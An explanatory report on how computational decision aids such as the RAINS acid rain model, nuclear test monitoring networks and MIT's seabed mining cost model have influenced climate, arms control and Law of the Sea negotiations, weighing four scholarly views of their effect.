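# The track record of computational decision aids in climate and arms control negotiations

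## What decision aids are and how negotiators use them

In international negotiation, a decision aid is a model, simulator or measuring system that governments or their advisers use to inform an agreement or to check later whether the parties are keeping to it. The practice goes back to 1958, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. Diplomats have since used such aids in talks on seabed mining, acid rain, climate change and Iran's nuclear programme.

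Governments with opposed interests often also disagree about facts, such as what a cut in pollution would cost, where the wind carries smoke, or whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. Decision aids are appealing because a calculation or measurement that both sides trusted would settle these disagreements. It is much harder to establish whether aids have gone further and changed what governments agreed, partly because people mean different things by "changed".

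### Three kinds of aid

Integrated assessment models are computer models that link emissions, environmental effects and costs. RAINS, a model of acid rain in Europe, links the sulphur that power stations emit to the harm it does to soils and lakes and to the cost of preventing it. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes two ways of running RAINS. A user can start from current policies and see the resulting emissions up to 40 years ahead, or start from a target and have the computer search for the cheapest way to reach it. This search, called cost optimisation, is probably the more consequential use because it produces a list of who should cut how much.

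Negotiators use simulators to test proposals during talks. C-ROADS, a climate simulator, projects the global temperature that would result from countries' emission pledges. Policy simulators like this are designed to be simple and fast so that delegates can run them without a specialist. The distinction between simulators and full models isn't sharp, though. According to Hordijk and Amann, politicians and officials with a few hours' training could use RAINS, a full model, to explore "What if…?" questions and usually had an answer within minutes.

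Monitoring systems check compliance. The worldwide network that monitors for nuclear explosions has more than 300 stations, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Of these, 170 are seismic stations, and the others detect radioactive material, underwater sound, or infrasound, which is airborne sound too low for people to hear. To find an underground explosion, analysts detect signals at separate stations, group those that seem to come from one event, and estimate where and when it happened. An international data centre in Vienna does these steps and offers technical advice on identifying the event, but each government decides for itself what the event was and, if it was a nuclear test, which country carried it out.

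Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is judging from data and inspections whether a party is keeping the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a briefing for US legislators, treats monitoring as a question of technical capability and verification as a question of whether that capability is adequate for national security. Two senators can agree on the smallest explosion that monitoring can detect and still disagree about whether it is small enough for national security.

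### How states make a treaty, and where an aid can enter

A multilateral treaty, meaning a treaty among many states, goes through four stages. Governments agree on a mandate that sets the purpose of the talks. Delegates negotiate a text. Governments then sign the text to signal that they intend to join, and later ratify it. Ratification binds them and in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. The treaty enters into force once enough states, or particular named states, have ratified it.

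The United Nations climate convention passed through these stages quickly. The General Assembly issued the mandate in December 1990, a negotiating committee adopted the text on 9 May 1992, 154 states had signed by the end of the Rio de Janeiro summit that June, and the convention entered into force on 21 March 1994, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference in the climate system. It became the foundation for later accords, the best known of which are the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement (Council on Foreign Relations, *UN Climate Talks*). The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the convention itself in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).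 Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026) reports that large numbers of American governors and lawmakers attended the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, but that the United States had no official presence.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a separate body that reviews research and negotiates no treaties. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 February 1995* (1995) describes the panel's task as assessing the science of climate change, its environmental and economic effects, and the possible responses.

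Governments have concluded three main treaties on nuclear testing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, points out that the treaty still allowed underground tests and that the nuclear powers all continued them. The treaty set up no international monitoring, so each nuclear power watched the others with its own equipment. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, caps underground tests at a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. It entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments negotiated new verification protocols. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and provides for the sensor network already described.

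Decision aids entered the 1996 test-ban negotiation at several points, first through its mandate. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms treaties, directed its negotiators to take into account the work of an existing group of seismic experts (*Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban*, 1996). The General Assembly's 1990 climate mandate did the same for the IPCC's work, so technical specialists had a recognised place in both negotiations before drafting began.

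Negotiators can next use decision aids when they work on the draft text, in which square brackets mark wording that some delegates do not accept. The Acronym Institute, which followed the test ban talks, describes the draft at the start of 1995 as a "heavily bracketed 'rolling text'". Where the brackets surround a number or a list of monitoring stations, delegates can use a model run or a technical paper to address that specific item. Ukraine, for instance, submitted proposals for infrasound stations, and France submitted a paper on combining underwater and seismic sensors. From January 1995, while they were still drafting, the negotiators could also look at a working trial seismic network, which ran under the Conference's auspices and was about as large as the primary network that the treaty would establish.

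Negotiators have little use for decision aids at adoption and signature. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and India withheld its agreement to the final draft of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Australia then took the identical text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

The aid itself can become a point of dispute during ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that opponents said a ban would hamper the modernisation of the American arsenal and that adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a special list have done so. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, names nine that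 have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

The monitoring network operates even though the test ban treaty is not in force, so a working aid does not guarantee a binding treaty. The network has not ended accusations of testing either. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

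### What "changed the outcome" can mean

Someone who says a decision aid changed a negotiation may be making any of five claims. The claims below go from weakest to strongest, with examples from the acid rain talks.

1. The aid changed what negotiators knew. Sample calculations with RAINS showed them that cutting sulphur where it did most harm would protect more of the environment, for less money, than equal cuts everywhere.
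2. The aid changed the agenda. Talks that began with nitrogen oxides alone widened to four pollutants, once negotiators had learned how the pollutants interact.
3. The aid changed the numbers in the text. Negotiators had been set on a uniform 60 per cent cut in sulphur, but a RAINS scenario with different cuts for different countries became the basis of the protocol they signed in 1994.
4. The aid decided whether there was an agreement at all. The model's builders claim this for the later agreement on several pollutants.
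5. The aid changed what states did afterwards, so that less sulphur fell on Europe than would have fallen without it.

An aid can succeed at one level and fail at a higher one. Governments may copy a model's figures into a treaty and then meet them for unrelated reasons, such as old factories closing or gas becoming cheaper than coal. In that case the air would have been just as clean without the model. Monitoring can also matter at the fourth level without affecting the third. For example, a government might sign a ban only because it expects to catch cheats, even though no figure in the treaty comes from seismometer data.

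Stronger claims also need stronger evidence. A researcher can test the first claim by asking delegates what they learned, and the third by comparing a model's output with the treaty. Testing the fourth and fifth requires working out what the parties would have agreed to, or done, without the aid.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to establish

Nobody can rerun a negotiation without the decision aid, so researchers rely mostly on testimony, most of it from people who built or used the aids. Hordijk led the RAINS project from 1984 to 1987 and Amann has led the work on the model since 1991, so their account of its success is well informed, but it is also an assessment of their own work. *The RAINS Model*, from their employer, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, goes further and claims that the agreement on several pollutants "could not have been negotiated"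 without a model of this type. This is a counterfactual offered with little support beyond the complexity of the problem.

Such accounts can also become less accurate over time. IIASA's *Air pollution control for healthier environment* (2017) places RAINS in the negotiations that led to Europe's 1979 air pollution convention, but IIASA only began developing the model in 1983. The error is probably innocent, but it favors IIASA's own model, as one would expect.

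Hordijk (1995), in *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*, complains that the literature often fails to separate integrated assessment as a process from the model as a tool. This distinction matters when deciding how much credit a model deserves for an agreement. Years of meetings in which scientists and officials from many countries reviewed each other's data might have produced much the same agreement with a cruder model, or with none. Researchers cannot rule this out by looking only at the finished treaty.

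Selective publication makes the track record even harder to judge. An institute has every reason to publish an account of how its model shaped a treaty, but a delegation that looked briefly at a model and set it aside has no reason to write about it, and the modellers seldom publicize such cases. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often aids work, and nobody knows by how much.

Governments have also reached important agreements without a model. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* (Hordijk, 1991) gives two examples: the first step against acid rain in Europe and North America, in 1985, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Hordijk had led the building of such a model, which gives his admission some weight. These examples are evidence against the claim that environmental treaties need a model, but weaker evidence against the claim that a model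 improves their terms. The 1985 acid rain deal set a flat 30 per cent cut for every country, about the simplest bargain available, whereas the 1994 protocol set different cuts for different countries. But the Cold War ended between the two deals, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of using a model.

The fifth level has the same difficulty. Hordijk and Amann report that European sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60 per cent over 20 years. In their chart of avoided emissions, they attribute part of the total to changes in the energy structure rather than to equipment that removes sulphur. Some of those changes might have happened without a treaty or a model.

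### Which evidence counts for more

Successive drafts are among the best evidence of whether a technical paper influenced a treaty's wording, because they are dated. The Conference on Disarmament lists the working papers of the test ban talks by date and by the delegation or official that submitted them, along with a rolling text of 1 April 1996 and chairman's drafts of 28 May, 28 June and 14 August. A historian can use such a list to see whether a clause changed after a technical paper arrived, and in which direction. Wording that predates the paper cannot have come from it. A change soon after the paper only suggests influence, since ministers may have struck a bargain in the same week for other reasons.

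Archives help with that, because a government's internal papers can show what its officials thought before anyone knew the outcome. Archives can also correct the record of how well an aid performed. After the Soviet Union broke up, researchers gained access to old seismic recordings from Central Asia. The National Academy of Sciences reports that the researchers used these recordings to locate 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, most of them below one kiloton, that more distant stations had not revealed.

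Testimony from opponents is valuable because they have no motive to overstate the aid's value. According to UNODA, India objected mainly to the 1996 text's rule for entry into force and to its lack of a dated commitment by the nuclear powers to disarm. Neither objection concerned seismology, so better instruments would probably not have won India's support. The motives of the American senators who warned of undetected cheating are less clear. Some may have voted no for that reason, while others may have cited weak monitoring because it sounded more respectable than their real reason. Such an objection is much stronger evidence if it matches what the objector wrote in private, or if the objector drops it once monitoring improves.

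## Four views of what the aids achieved

The dispute over whether the senators who cited weak monitoring in 1999 meant what they said is part of a larger disagreement. People who have built or studied decision aids explain the same negotiations in four ways. Some think a credible model can change a government's position. Others think governments decide on political grounds and then choose whichever technical argument suits them. A third group suspects that aids influence the talks through value judgements that few delegates examine. The fourth gives most weight to who built and ran the aid. These views overlap, and nearly all the writers below accept part of a rival view.

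### The model-builders' view

Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four policy negotiations in which analytic models played a part, including the Law of the Sea talks. He thinks a model can do much of a human mediator's work: helping the parties learn, shaping the agenda, getting them talking, and pointing to deals that leave both sides better off. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

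1. Part of what keeps negotiators apart is disagreement about facts, such as what a proposal would cost.
2. Giving way to an opponent is expensive. The opponent will expect more next time, and critics at home will call it weakness.
3. Giving way to a calculation is cheaper, provided that both sides regard the model as credible and independent.
4. So a model of this kind can move governments that would not have moved for each other.

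In Sebenius's words, adversaries can be "convinced" to leave entrenched positions without "conceding" to one another.

A model can also help two sides profit from a disagreement, which he calls dovetailing their differences. Suppose one state will run a shared gas field and pay its neighbour for access. The operator expects revenue of $60 million a year, while the neighbour expects $100 million. They cannot agree on a fixed fee, because the neighbour wants $40 million and the operator will pay no more than $24 million. Both could accept a 40 per cent share of revenue, since the operator expects to pay $24 million and the neighbour expects to receive $40 million. Negotiators are more likely to spot such a bargain if a model shows the two forecasts side by side.

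IIASA argues from complexity instead. It says the agreement on several pollutants needed a model like RAINS because of the many links among polluters, pollutants and ecosystems, and a range of trade-offs it calls "potentially overwhelming". If each of 35 countries chooses among only three possible cuts for each of four pollutants, there are 3¹⁴⁰ possible packages, or more than 10⁶⁶, which no delegation could search by hand. But delegates can settle on a simple rule, as they did in 1985, so the complexity argument shows only that they needed a computer to find the cheapest package. IIASA also made its claim in about 1998, before governments had signed the agreement.

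Model-builders admit limits. IIASA grants that consensus on cutting emissions also required "tactical diplomacy". Sebenius goes further, saying models may prove irrelevant where the negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. This is a large concession, since values clash in many of the negotiations that matter most. It also makes the view harder to test, because defenders of a failed model can always say afterwards that the dispute was about values. A fair test has to identify those disputes beforehand.

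### The politics-first view

In the 1980s the American and Soviet governments spent most of a decade renegotiating how to verify limits on underground tests that both said they were already observing. The stated problem was verification. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the real one was that several American administrations did not want to stop testing. Their argument generalises:

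1. A government decides whether it wants a limit on military and political grounds.
2. Every measurement has some uncertainty, so a government that does not want the limit can always call the uncertainty too large.
3. The agencies that judge whether the measurement is good enough are often the ones that would lose by the limit.
4. Better measurement will therefore not produce agreement by itself, and a government's technical objections are a poor guide to what is really in the way.

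The dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields is a good example of their second premise. In the 1970s American analysts thought their yield estimates were accurate within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would nearly always register between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered that adequate. The Reagan administration cited the same factor of two as a reason to doubt that anyone could verify the treaty. The standard could have changed in good faith, because what counts as adequate depends on how useful cheating would be, and Defense Department witnesses argued that violations of that size had become more useful to the Soviet military. It is harder to explain why the administration complained that it had no data from Soviet territory while turning down seismic stations that would have supplied it.

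Van der Vink and Paine had as much reason to think well of seismology as Hordijk and Amann had to think well of RAINS. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists that was installing stations in the former Soviet Union. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up stations around the Soviet test site and gone to court for the release of Soviet test data.

International relations theory offers a broader version of the view. Sprinz (1992) criticized studies of environmental regulation for explaining it mainly by cross-border pollution and neglecting domestic politics, and he tested both explanations on the acid rain agreements. *International Environmental Agreements and Domestic Politics* (2000) examines the same agreements to explain why some states push for regulation while others hold back, and why some do more than they promised and others less. If domestic politics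 explains these differences, an analyst could predict a government's position from factors such as the damage to its forests, the cost to its power stations and who votes for it, without knowing what its delegates had learned from any model.

This reasoning has a gap, because governments do not always know where their interests lie. A minister who learns from a model that most of the acid falling on the country's lakes comes from domestic power stations may change position purely out of self-interest. The decision would still be political, but the model would have changed it. To rule this out, a defender of the politics-first view has to show that governments already knew their interests before the aid arrived.

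Van der Vink and Paine accept that technical limits on monitoring once seriously constrained progress towards a test ban, but say this was no longer true by the time they wrote. They think opponents of a ban used the American-Soviet negotiation to delay one, but that the two countries' acceptance of intrusive verification still set a useful precedent for a worldwide ban.

### The hidden-assumptions view

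European officials working on acid rain repeatedly looked into cost-benefit analysis, which compares the monetary value of pollution damage with the cost of cutting emissions, but they found little use for the results. They turned instead to critical loads, which are estimates of how much pollution an ecosystem can receive without lasting harm. Patt (1999), in *Separating Analysis from Politics*, found that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political decisions as cost-benefit analysis, yet policy-makers saw them as less value-laden and more reliable.

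Someone has to decide which species a critical load should protect and how much damage counts as harm. A limit strict enough for the most sensitive fish in a lake will cost more to meet than one that protects only the hardier species, and chemistry cannot determine which fish matter. People argue about this choice when a cost-benefit analysis presents it as a price, but a critical load makes it look like a property of the lake.

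As a general argument:

1. Every model requires some choices that evidence cannot settle.
2. Modellers make these choices early, and negotiators mostly see the results.
3. Negotiators who want an agreement soon have little reason to go back and ask about them.
4. The choices therefore shape the agreement without anyone having bargained over them.

Patt concludes that the desire for rapid action led policy-makers to ignore or overlook the politics in the analysis, which directly supports the third premise.

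Scholars of climate scenarios have a similar worry about pathways, which are modelled routes from today's emissions to some future target. Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, suggest that pathways have a "world-making" power and can help bring about the futures they describe. On this view, governments and investors start to treat a future as the plan once it appears in enough official scenarios. According to the Tyndall Centre's *Beyond integrated assessments* (2025), the outputs of integrated assessment models dominate the pathways in the IPCC process, which then frame decisions in global negotiations. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, compared the models' place in IPCC reports with their share of the literature on climate policy. They found the models overrepresented by a factor of ten in the reports and by a factor of twenty in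 the summaries for policymakers. These figures measure prominence, and a prominent model may still have little effect on what delegates agree.

Every model used as a decision aid in this field almost certainly contains value judgements. It is much harder to show that different judgements would have led to a different agreement, because the governments that stood to lose may have noticed those judgements and bargained around them, or politics may have determined the result anyway. Patt's findings establish that the critical loads work contained value judgements, and make it plausible that different ones would have changed the agreement. Beck and Mahony say only that pathways "potentially" shape the world.

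None of these writers wants to abolish models. Patt calls the results of European acid rain policy impressive and says critical loads contributed significantly to it. In *Integrated assessment models of climate change*, Schneider and Kuntz-Duriseti (2001) want modellers to explain how they treat extreme events, adaptation, technological change and even "imaginable" surprises, so that the models clarify more than they obscure.

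But openness may make the aids less effective. Sebenius's mediating model has to appear independent, and critical loads apparently helped because they looked neutral. If modellers disclose every value judgement, delegates may start to bargain over the model as they used to bargain over the treaty. A defender of the hidden-assumptions view can reply that they should, since those judgements were political all along. The two camps are to some extent describing the same mechanism, but they disagree about whether it helps negotiators or deceives them.

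### The joint-construction view

If value judgements in a model are unavoidable, the parties could make them together. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, argue for this. Nyhart had led the MIT team whose simulation of deep-ocean mining featured in the Law of the Sea talks. Their case has four steps:

1. When each side brings its own model, the models become weapons, in what earlier writers had called "the battle of the print-out".
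2. Negotiators who build a model together have to state their assumptions, and the unrealistic ones come to light.
3. People are readier to accept the results of a process they feel they own.
4. Hence a simple model that the parties have built themselves can do more for an agreement than a better one that experts hand to them.

The parties would first agree on a set of data. They would then use the model to find out which uncertainties affect the result, commission research only on those, and try out proposals. Once they reached an agreement, they could keep running the same model to monitor how the agreement was working and to settle new disputes.

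Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, contrasts this with the usual practice, in which technical experts from each delegation try to agree on a model and report back to negotiators who had no part in it. The negotiators at best take the result at face value, and at worst ignore it unless it suits a strategy they already had. He says the arrangement has a "false aura of objectivity", because technicians are no better than policy-makers at setting aside their own interests. He shares the hidden-assumptions critics' diagnosis and the politics-first view of how governments treat unwelcome results, but he thinks a different process would fix both problems.

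Cash, Clark and colleagues, a later research group working mostly on development and the environment, tried to say more exactly what such a process has to achieve. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), they argue that information must be salient, credible and legitimate to influence decisions. Information is salient if it is relevant to the choices a particular person or government faces. It is credible if they think it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was unbiased and politically and procedurally fair. Because all three are judgements by an audience, people in Delhi can see a model as illegitimate even if people in Washington find it credible.

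Each of the three attributes has a threshold, and information that falls below any one of them is likely to fail however well it does on the other two. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored because its questions did not interest them. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy, as participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were involved. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) restates the claim in terms of managing the boundary between knowledge and action to raise all three attributes at once.

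The joint-construction view also has difficulties, several of which its proponents acknowledge. Cash and colleagues point out that strengthening one attribute can weaken another. Involving officials in the research makes it more relevant to them, but outsiders may then suspect that politics has biased the science. They also say that thresholds exist without saying where they lie, which makes it easy to explain any failure afterwards by naming whichever attribute was missing. Their evidence comes from water management in the United States, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, none of which involves military rivals.

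Nyhart and Samarasan describe their paper as a reasoned argument that does not rest on research findings. They report a study of talks about monitoring oil exploration off New England, in which the negotiators used essentially no computer models, partly because they distrusted the data and the implicit assumptions. They also discuss a problem with their own program, ONDINE, to which each side privately reports the worst terms it would accept. Each side can gain by exaggerating if the other is honest. Suppose a seller would take 80, a buyer would pay 100, and they have agreed to let the program split the difference. Honest reports give a price of 90, but the seller can raise it to 97.5 by reporting 95, or the buyer can lower it to 82.5 by reporting 85. If both exaggerate this way, the program finds no overlap and they lose a deal that both wanted. In 1979 the economist Roger Myerson proved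 more generally that, in simplified bargaining problems, no procedure can guarantee both complete honesty and an outcome that wastes nothing.

### Where the views disagree

Many negotiations can't be used to tell which of these views is right. All four can explain why a government that already wanted a deal would adopt a credible model's figures. The useful cases are those where the views lead to different predictions, and these differences concern four questions.

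1. Can a calculation move a government? Model-builders expect some governments to accept terms worse than their opening position soon after seeing a model's results, with nothing else in their politics having changed. On the politics-first view such cases should be rare, and closer study should usually turn up a change of minister, a side payment or a fall in the cost of complying. Seabed mining, acid rain and climate pledges are the main tests.

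2. Do built-in assumptions steer results? If they do, changing a disputed assumption should change the terms that negotiators treat as reasonable, and delegates should often be unable to say what the assumption was. A politics-first writer would expect the losers to find it and fight it. The joint-construction writers expect hidden steering mainly where outsiders built the model. Climate-economy models provide most of the evidence, and the breakout-time estimates in the Iran talks provide some more.

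3. Does better measurement remove an obstacle? Model-builders would expect objections about monitoring to fade as instruments improve. If van der Vink and Paine are right, the objectors will raise the standard or find a new complaint. The long argument over nuclear testing suits this question well because the instruments improved so much while it went on.

4. Does shared work create trust that lasts? *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* reports that jointly run centres for satellite data built enough trust to bring together agencies that had long guarded their data. Those agencies were not aiming missiles at each other. Between adversaries, the joint-construction view implies that cooperation among technical staff should survive at least some bad years between their governments, and that a system one side built alone should win less acceptance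 than an equally accurate one they built together. Model-builders would expect no such difference once both systems were credible, and on the politics-first view the cooperation should end when either government stops wanting it.

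## Can a model move negotiators off their positions? Seabed mining and the Law of the Sea

This report covers seabed mining, which concerns neither climate nor arms control, because Sebenius and other model-builders first drew from it the idea that a computer model can mediate. The negotiations are also unusually well documented. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the talks on what mining companies should pay, wrote down what each side offered, what he thought each offer was worth and why he kept changing his own proposals.

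### The dispute over payments

Manganese nodules are metal-bearing lumps of mineral on the deep ocean floor. *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa, 1999) traces interest in mining them to John Mero, who estimated in 1965 that the Pacific alone held 1.66 trillion tons and that mining would be profitable. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the "common heritage of mankind", to be mined especially for the benefit of developing countries. The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met from 1973 to 1982, planned an international authority that would license mining companies and collect payments from them.

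Developing countries, which negotiated as the Group of 77, wanted the Authority to receive a large income, some of it before mining began. India proposed a $60 million bonus, due when a company signed its contract. The United States, Japan and the European Economic Community (EEC) objected to heavy early payments. The Soviet Union argued that it was part of mankind and so already had a right to mine, though it was willing to pay a royalty (a percentage of sales).

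No company had ever run a commercial seabed mine, and nodules had no market price. In the official records of the United Nations (1978), Koh reports that some delegates thought any detailed terms would rest on guesses. They pointed to the enormous cost overruns on the Alaska pipeline and North Sea oil, and wanted the treaty to contain only general principles. Others thought detailed terms were difficult but possible, and the group agreed to try to write them. Its financial experts found they could not start without shared assumptions, and agreed that the best available came from a new study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

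### How the MIT model worked

The calculation has six steps.

1. Describe a hypothetical mine. One company collects nodules with an average metal content of 2.8 per cent, ships them ashore and extracts nickel, copper and cobalt.
2. Estimate its costs. MIT put these at $559 million to develop the project and $100 million a year to run it.
3. Estimate its revenue, which is the metal produced times the price. This came to $258 million a year.
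4. Set out the money going in and out each year, from the first spending on development through 25 years of production, after national taxes.
5. Find the internal rate of return. This is the yearly interest rate r at which the cash flows C, discounted back to the start, sum to zero: Σ Cₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ = 0. A company will compare r with what it could earn elsewhere.
6. Add a proposed payment to the Authority and calculate r again. The fall in r is the burden on the company.

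The type of payment matters as well as its size. Suppose a mine costs $100 million and the company recovers its money, plus any profit, a year later. The mine is equally likely to be weak, with a profit of $10 million, or strong, with a profit of $50 million. The Authority would receive an average of $15 million from either a fixed fee of that amount or half the profit.

| Payment | Company's profit, weak mine | Company's profit, strong mine | Average |
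|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $50m | $30m |
| Fixed fee of $15m | −$5m | $35m | $15m |
| Half the profit | $5m | $25m | $15m |

The company does equally well on average either way, but the fee makes a weak mine lose money, which may deter its lenders. The profit share passes that risk to the Authority, which receives either $5 million or $25 million instead of a guaranteed $15 million. A royalty is in between, because it drops when metal prices fall but not when costs rise.

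Early payments are especially expensive. For a company that requires a return of 15 per cent a year, paying $60 million at signing is as expensive as paying $488 million fifteen years later (60 × 1.15¹⁵ ≈ 488). India's bonus would therefore have used up much of what the Authority could have collected later from a successful mine.

### What the delegates did with it

In *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, Koh describes reducing the financial talks from about 140 delegations to an expert group of about 30, and finally to four: Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan for the Group of 77, and the United States. He credits non-governmental organisations with bringing independent experts to meet delegates and helping developing countries close the "knowledge gap", though his outline does not mention the MIT team. His May 1978 memorandum also came with a glossary of 17 terms, in which he explained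 the internal rate of return to diplomats who may never have needed it before.

That memorandum made the offers comparable. Governments had proposed different mixtures of royalties and profit shares, with different definitions of profit, so nobody could easily tell how far apart the offers were. Koh used MIT's cost and revenue figures to calculate what the Authority would receive from one mine over 20 years. The total was $1,600 million under India's proposal, $1,050 million under Norway's, $335 million under the American one, $240 million under Japan's and $151 million under the EEC's.

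In September 1978 Koh left the bonus out of his compromise. He explained that even a small one would noticeably lower the company's rate of return and make the Authority less able to collect far larger sums later. He aimed for a return of about 15 per cent after tax, which he called "the golden mean".

By the following August Koh had also given up charging all mines the same share of profit. His group had explained in a paper that a single rate would either deter investors or collect too little from rich mines. Under his new scheme the Authority's share rose in steps with the company's yearly return, from 35 to 50 per cent until the company had recovered its development costs with 10 per cent interest, and from 40 to 70 per cent after that.

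The records for 1979 (United Nations, 1980) give results for six versions of the MIT mine. Three are below, with the Authority's total income followed by the company's rate of return. The poor mine has higher costs and less metal in its nodules. The rich one has MIT's original costs, but metal prices start higher and keep rising.

| Proposal | Poor mine | MIT's baseline | Rich mine |
|---|---|---|---|
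| Draft treaty, early 1979 | $455m, 5.7% | $882m, 13.2% | $2,696m, 23.0% |
| Koh, August 1979 | $258m, 6.1% | $574m, 13.8% | $1,964m, 23.9% |
| United States, August 1979 | $141m, 6.5% | $372m, 14.5% | $1,185m, 25.0% |

In the baseline case, the American terms would have cost the Authority $510 million compared with the draft treaty, yet raised the company's return by only 1.3 percentage points. Under all three proposals, the return differed by 17 to 19 points between a poor mine and a rich one. The most useful lesson the delegates could have taken from the model is probably that an investor had much more reason to worry about metal prices and engineering costs than about the terms they were fighting over.

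The conference included Koh's August 1979 rates in the convention it adopted in 1982. There is therefore a good case that the model influenced the numbers in the text, which cannot be said of most decision aids.

### How much credit the model deserves

The conference's 1977 draft already combined a royalty with a profit share and included a measure of the company's rate of return. MIT's report came out in 1978, so it cannot have been the source of that structure.

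The first reason Koh gave for dropping the bonus was that the industrialised countries would not accept an early payment of any size, so he might well have dropped it without the model's calculation. But the calculation gave developing countries a way to agree without seeming to give in. Sebenius's theory is about this kind of face-saving, but the records do not show whether it persuaded them.

The model could not determine one of the most valuable numbers in the deal, the share of a company's profit that came from mining. The industrialised countries said the Authority could claim a share of the profit from mining but not from processing the metal on land. A single company would do both, so its profit had to be divided. Dividing it in proportion to the capital invested gave mining about 20 per cent. Treating transport and processing as services, and crediting the remaining profit to mining,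 could give mining as much as 60 per cent. Koh wrote that neither method was more logical and that the answer had to be a political compromise. He chose 40 per cent, a figure Norway's Jens Evensen had suggested. By August 1979 he had moved to the capital-based method with a minimum of 25 per cent.

The movement was also rather one-sided. On the same version of the model, the Authority's baseline income fell from $882 million under the draft treaty to $574 million under Koh's August proposal. The American offer was worth $335 million in May 1978 and $372 million in August 1979, when the calculation covered five more years of production. One could reasonably argue that the Group of 77 would have had to give ground even without the model, because the industrialised countries had the money and the technology. A model-builder could answer that the United States also faced a final text less generous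 to its companies than its own proposal. The evidence fits both views because we don't know how the negotiations would have gone without the model.

Koh thought most of the negotiating group, from developed and developing countries alike, would agree that MIT's estimate was the most reliable available. He had found a rival European study much less detailed. The MIT model's ties to the American government were nonetheless good reason to distrust it. Nyhart (1978) prepared *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, an American government agency. Antrim, who co-wrote the report, analysed Norway's 1979 proposal with Sebenius, who served on the American delegation.

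The developing countries may have accepted the model because its errors favoured them. Several delegations noted that newer studies put the metal content at 2.4 per cent. With prices and costs unchanged, that would cut the yearly profit in Koh's arithmetic from $104 million to about $67 million. Later estimates also suggested that MIT's development costs were too low. By 1979 Koh was citing $750 million for the same three-metal mine at current prices, and *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) gives a gross investment of almost $1.5 billion, in 1980 dollars. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase. An American model that made seabed mining look this profitable did little to weaken the case of countries that wanted a large share of the profits, so their acceptance of it is weaker evidence of trust than it seems.

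In 1983 Nyhart and Sebenius discussed the model's role on a panel with Koh and Elliot Richardson, who had led the American delegation. Koh's 1978 and 1979 reports are better evidence than the panelists' recollections, because he wrote them during the talks and recorded the objections. Judging by these reports, the model gave the two sides a common way to price proposals and probably helped Koh design terms that adjusted to a mine's success. It is much less clear that the model led any government to accept a position it would otherwise have rejected.

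### The American rejection

The Reagan administration took office in January 1981 and reconsidered the whole treaty. At the final session in April 1982, the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Koh (1983), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, found it ironic that the United States, which had always insisted on consensus, called the vote and then voted against the convention.

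One American objection was to the convention's limit on how much metal companies could mine from the seabed. Koh called this "more of an ideological than a functional problem". He cited experts, some of them American, who projected that the limit would still leave enough mine sites for every company likely to want one over the next twenty years. If they were right, the limit would not have kept American companies from getting sites, but the administration opposed it anyway. The companies were not reassured either, and GAO (1982), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that they had sharply cut their investment, mainly because they thought the draft treaty gave that investment too little protection.

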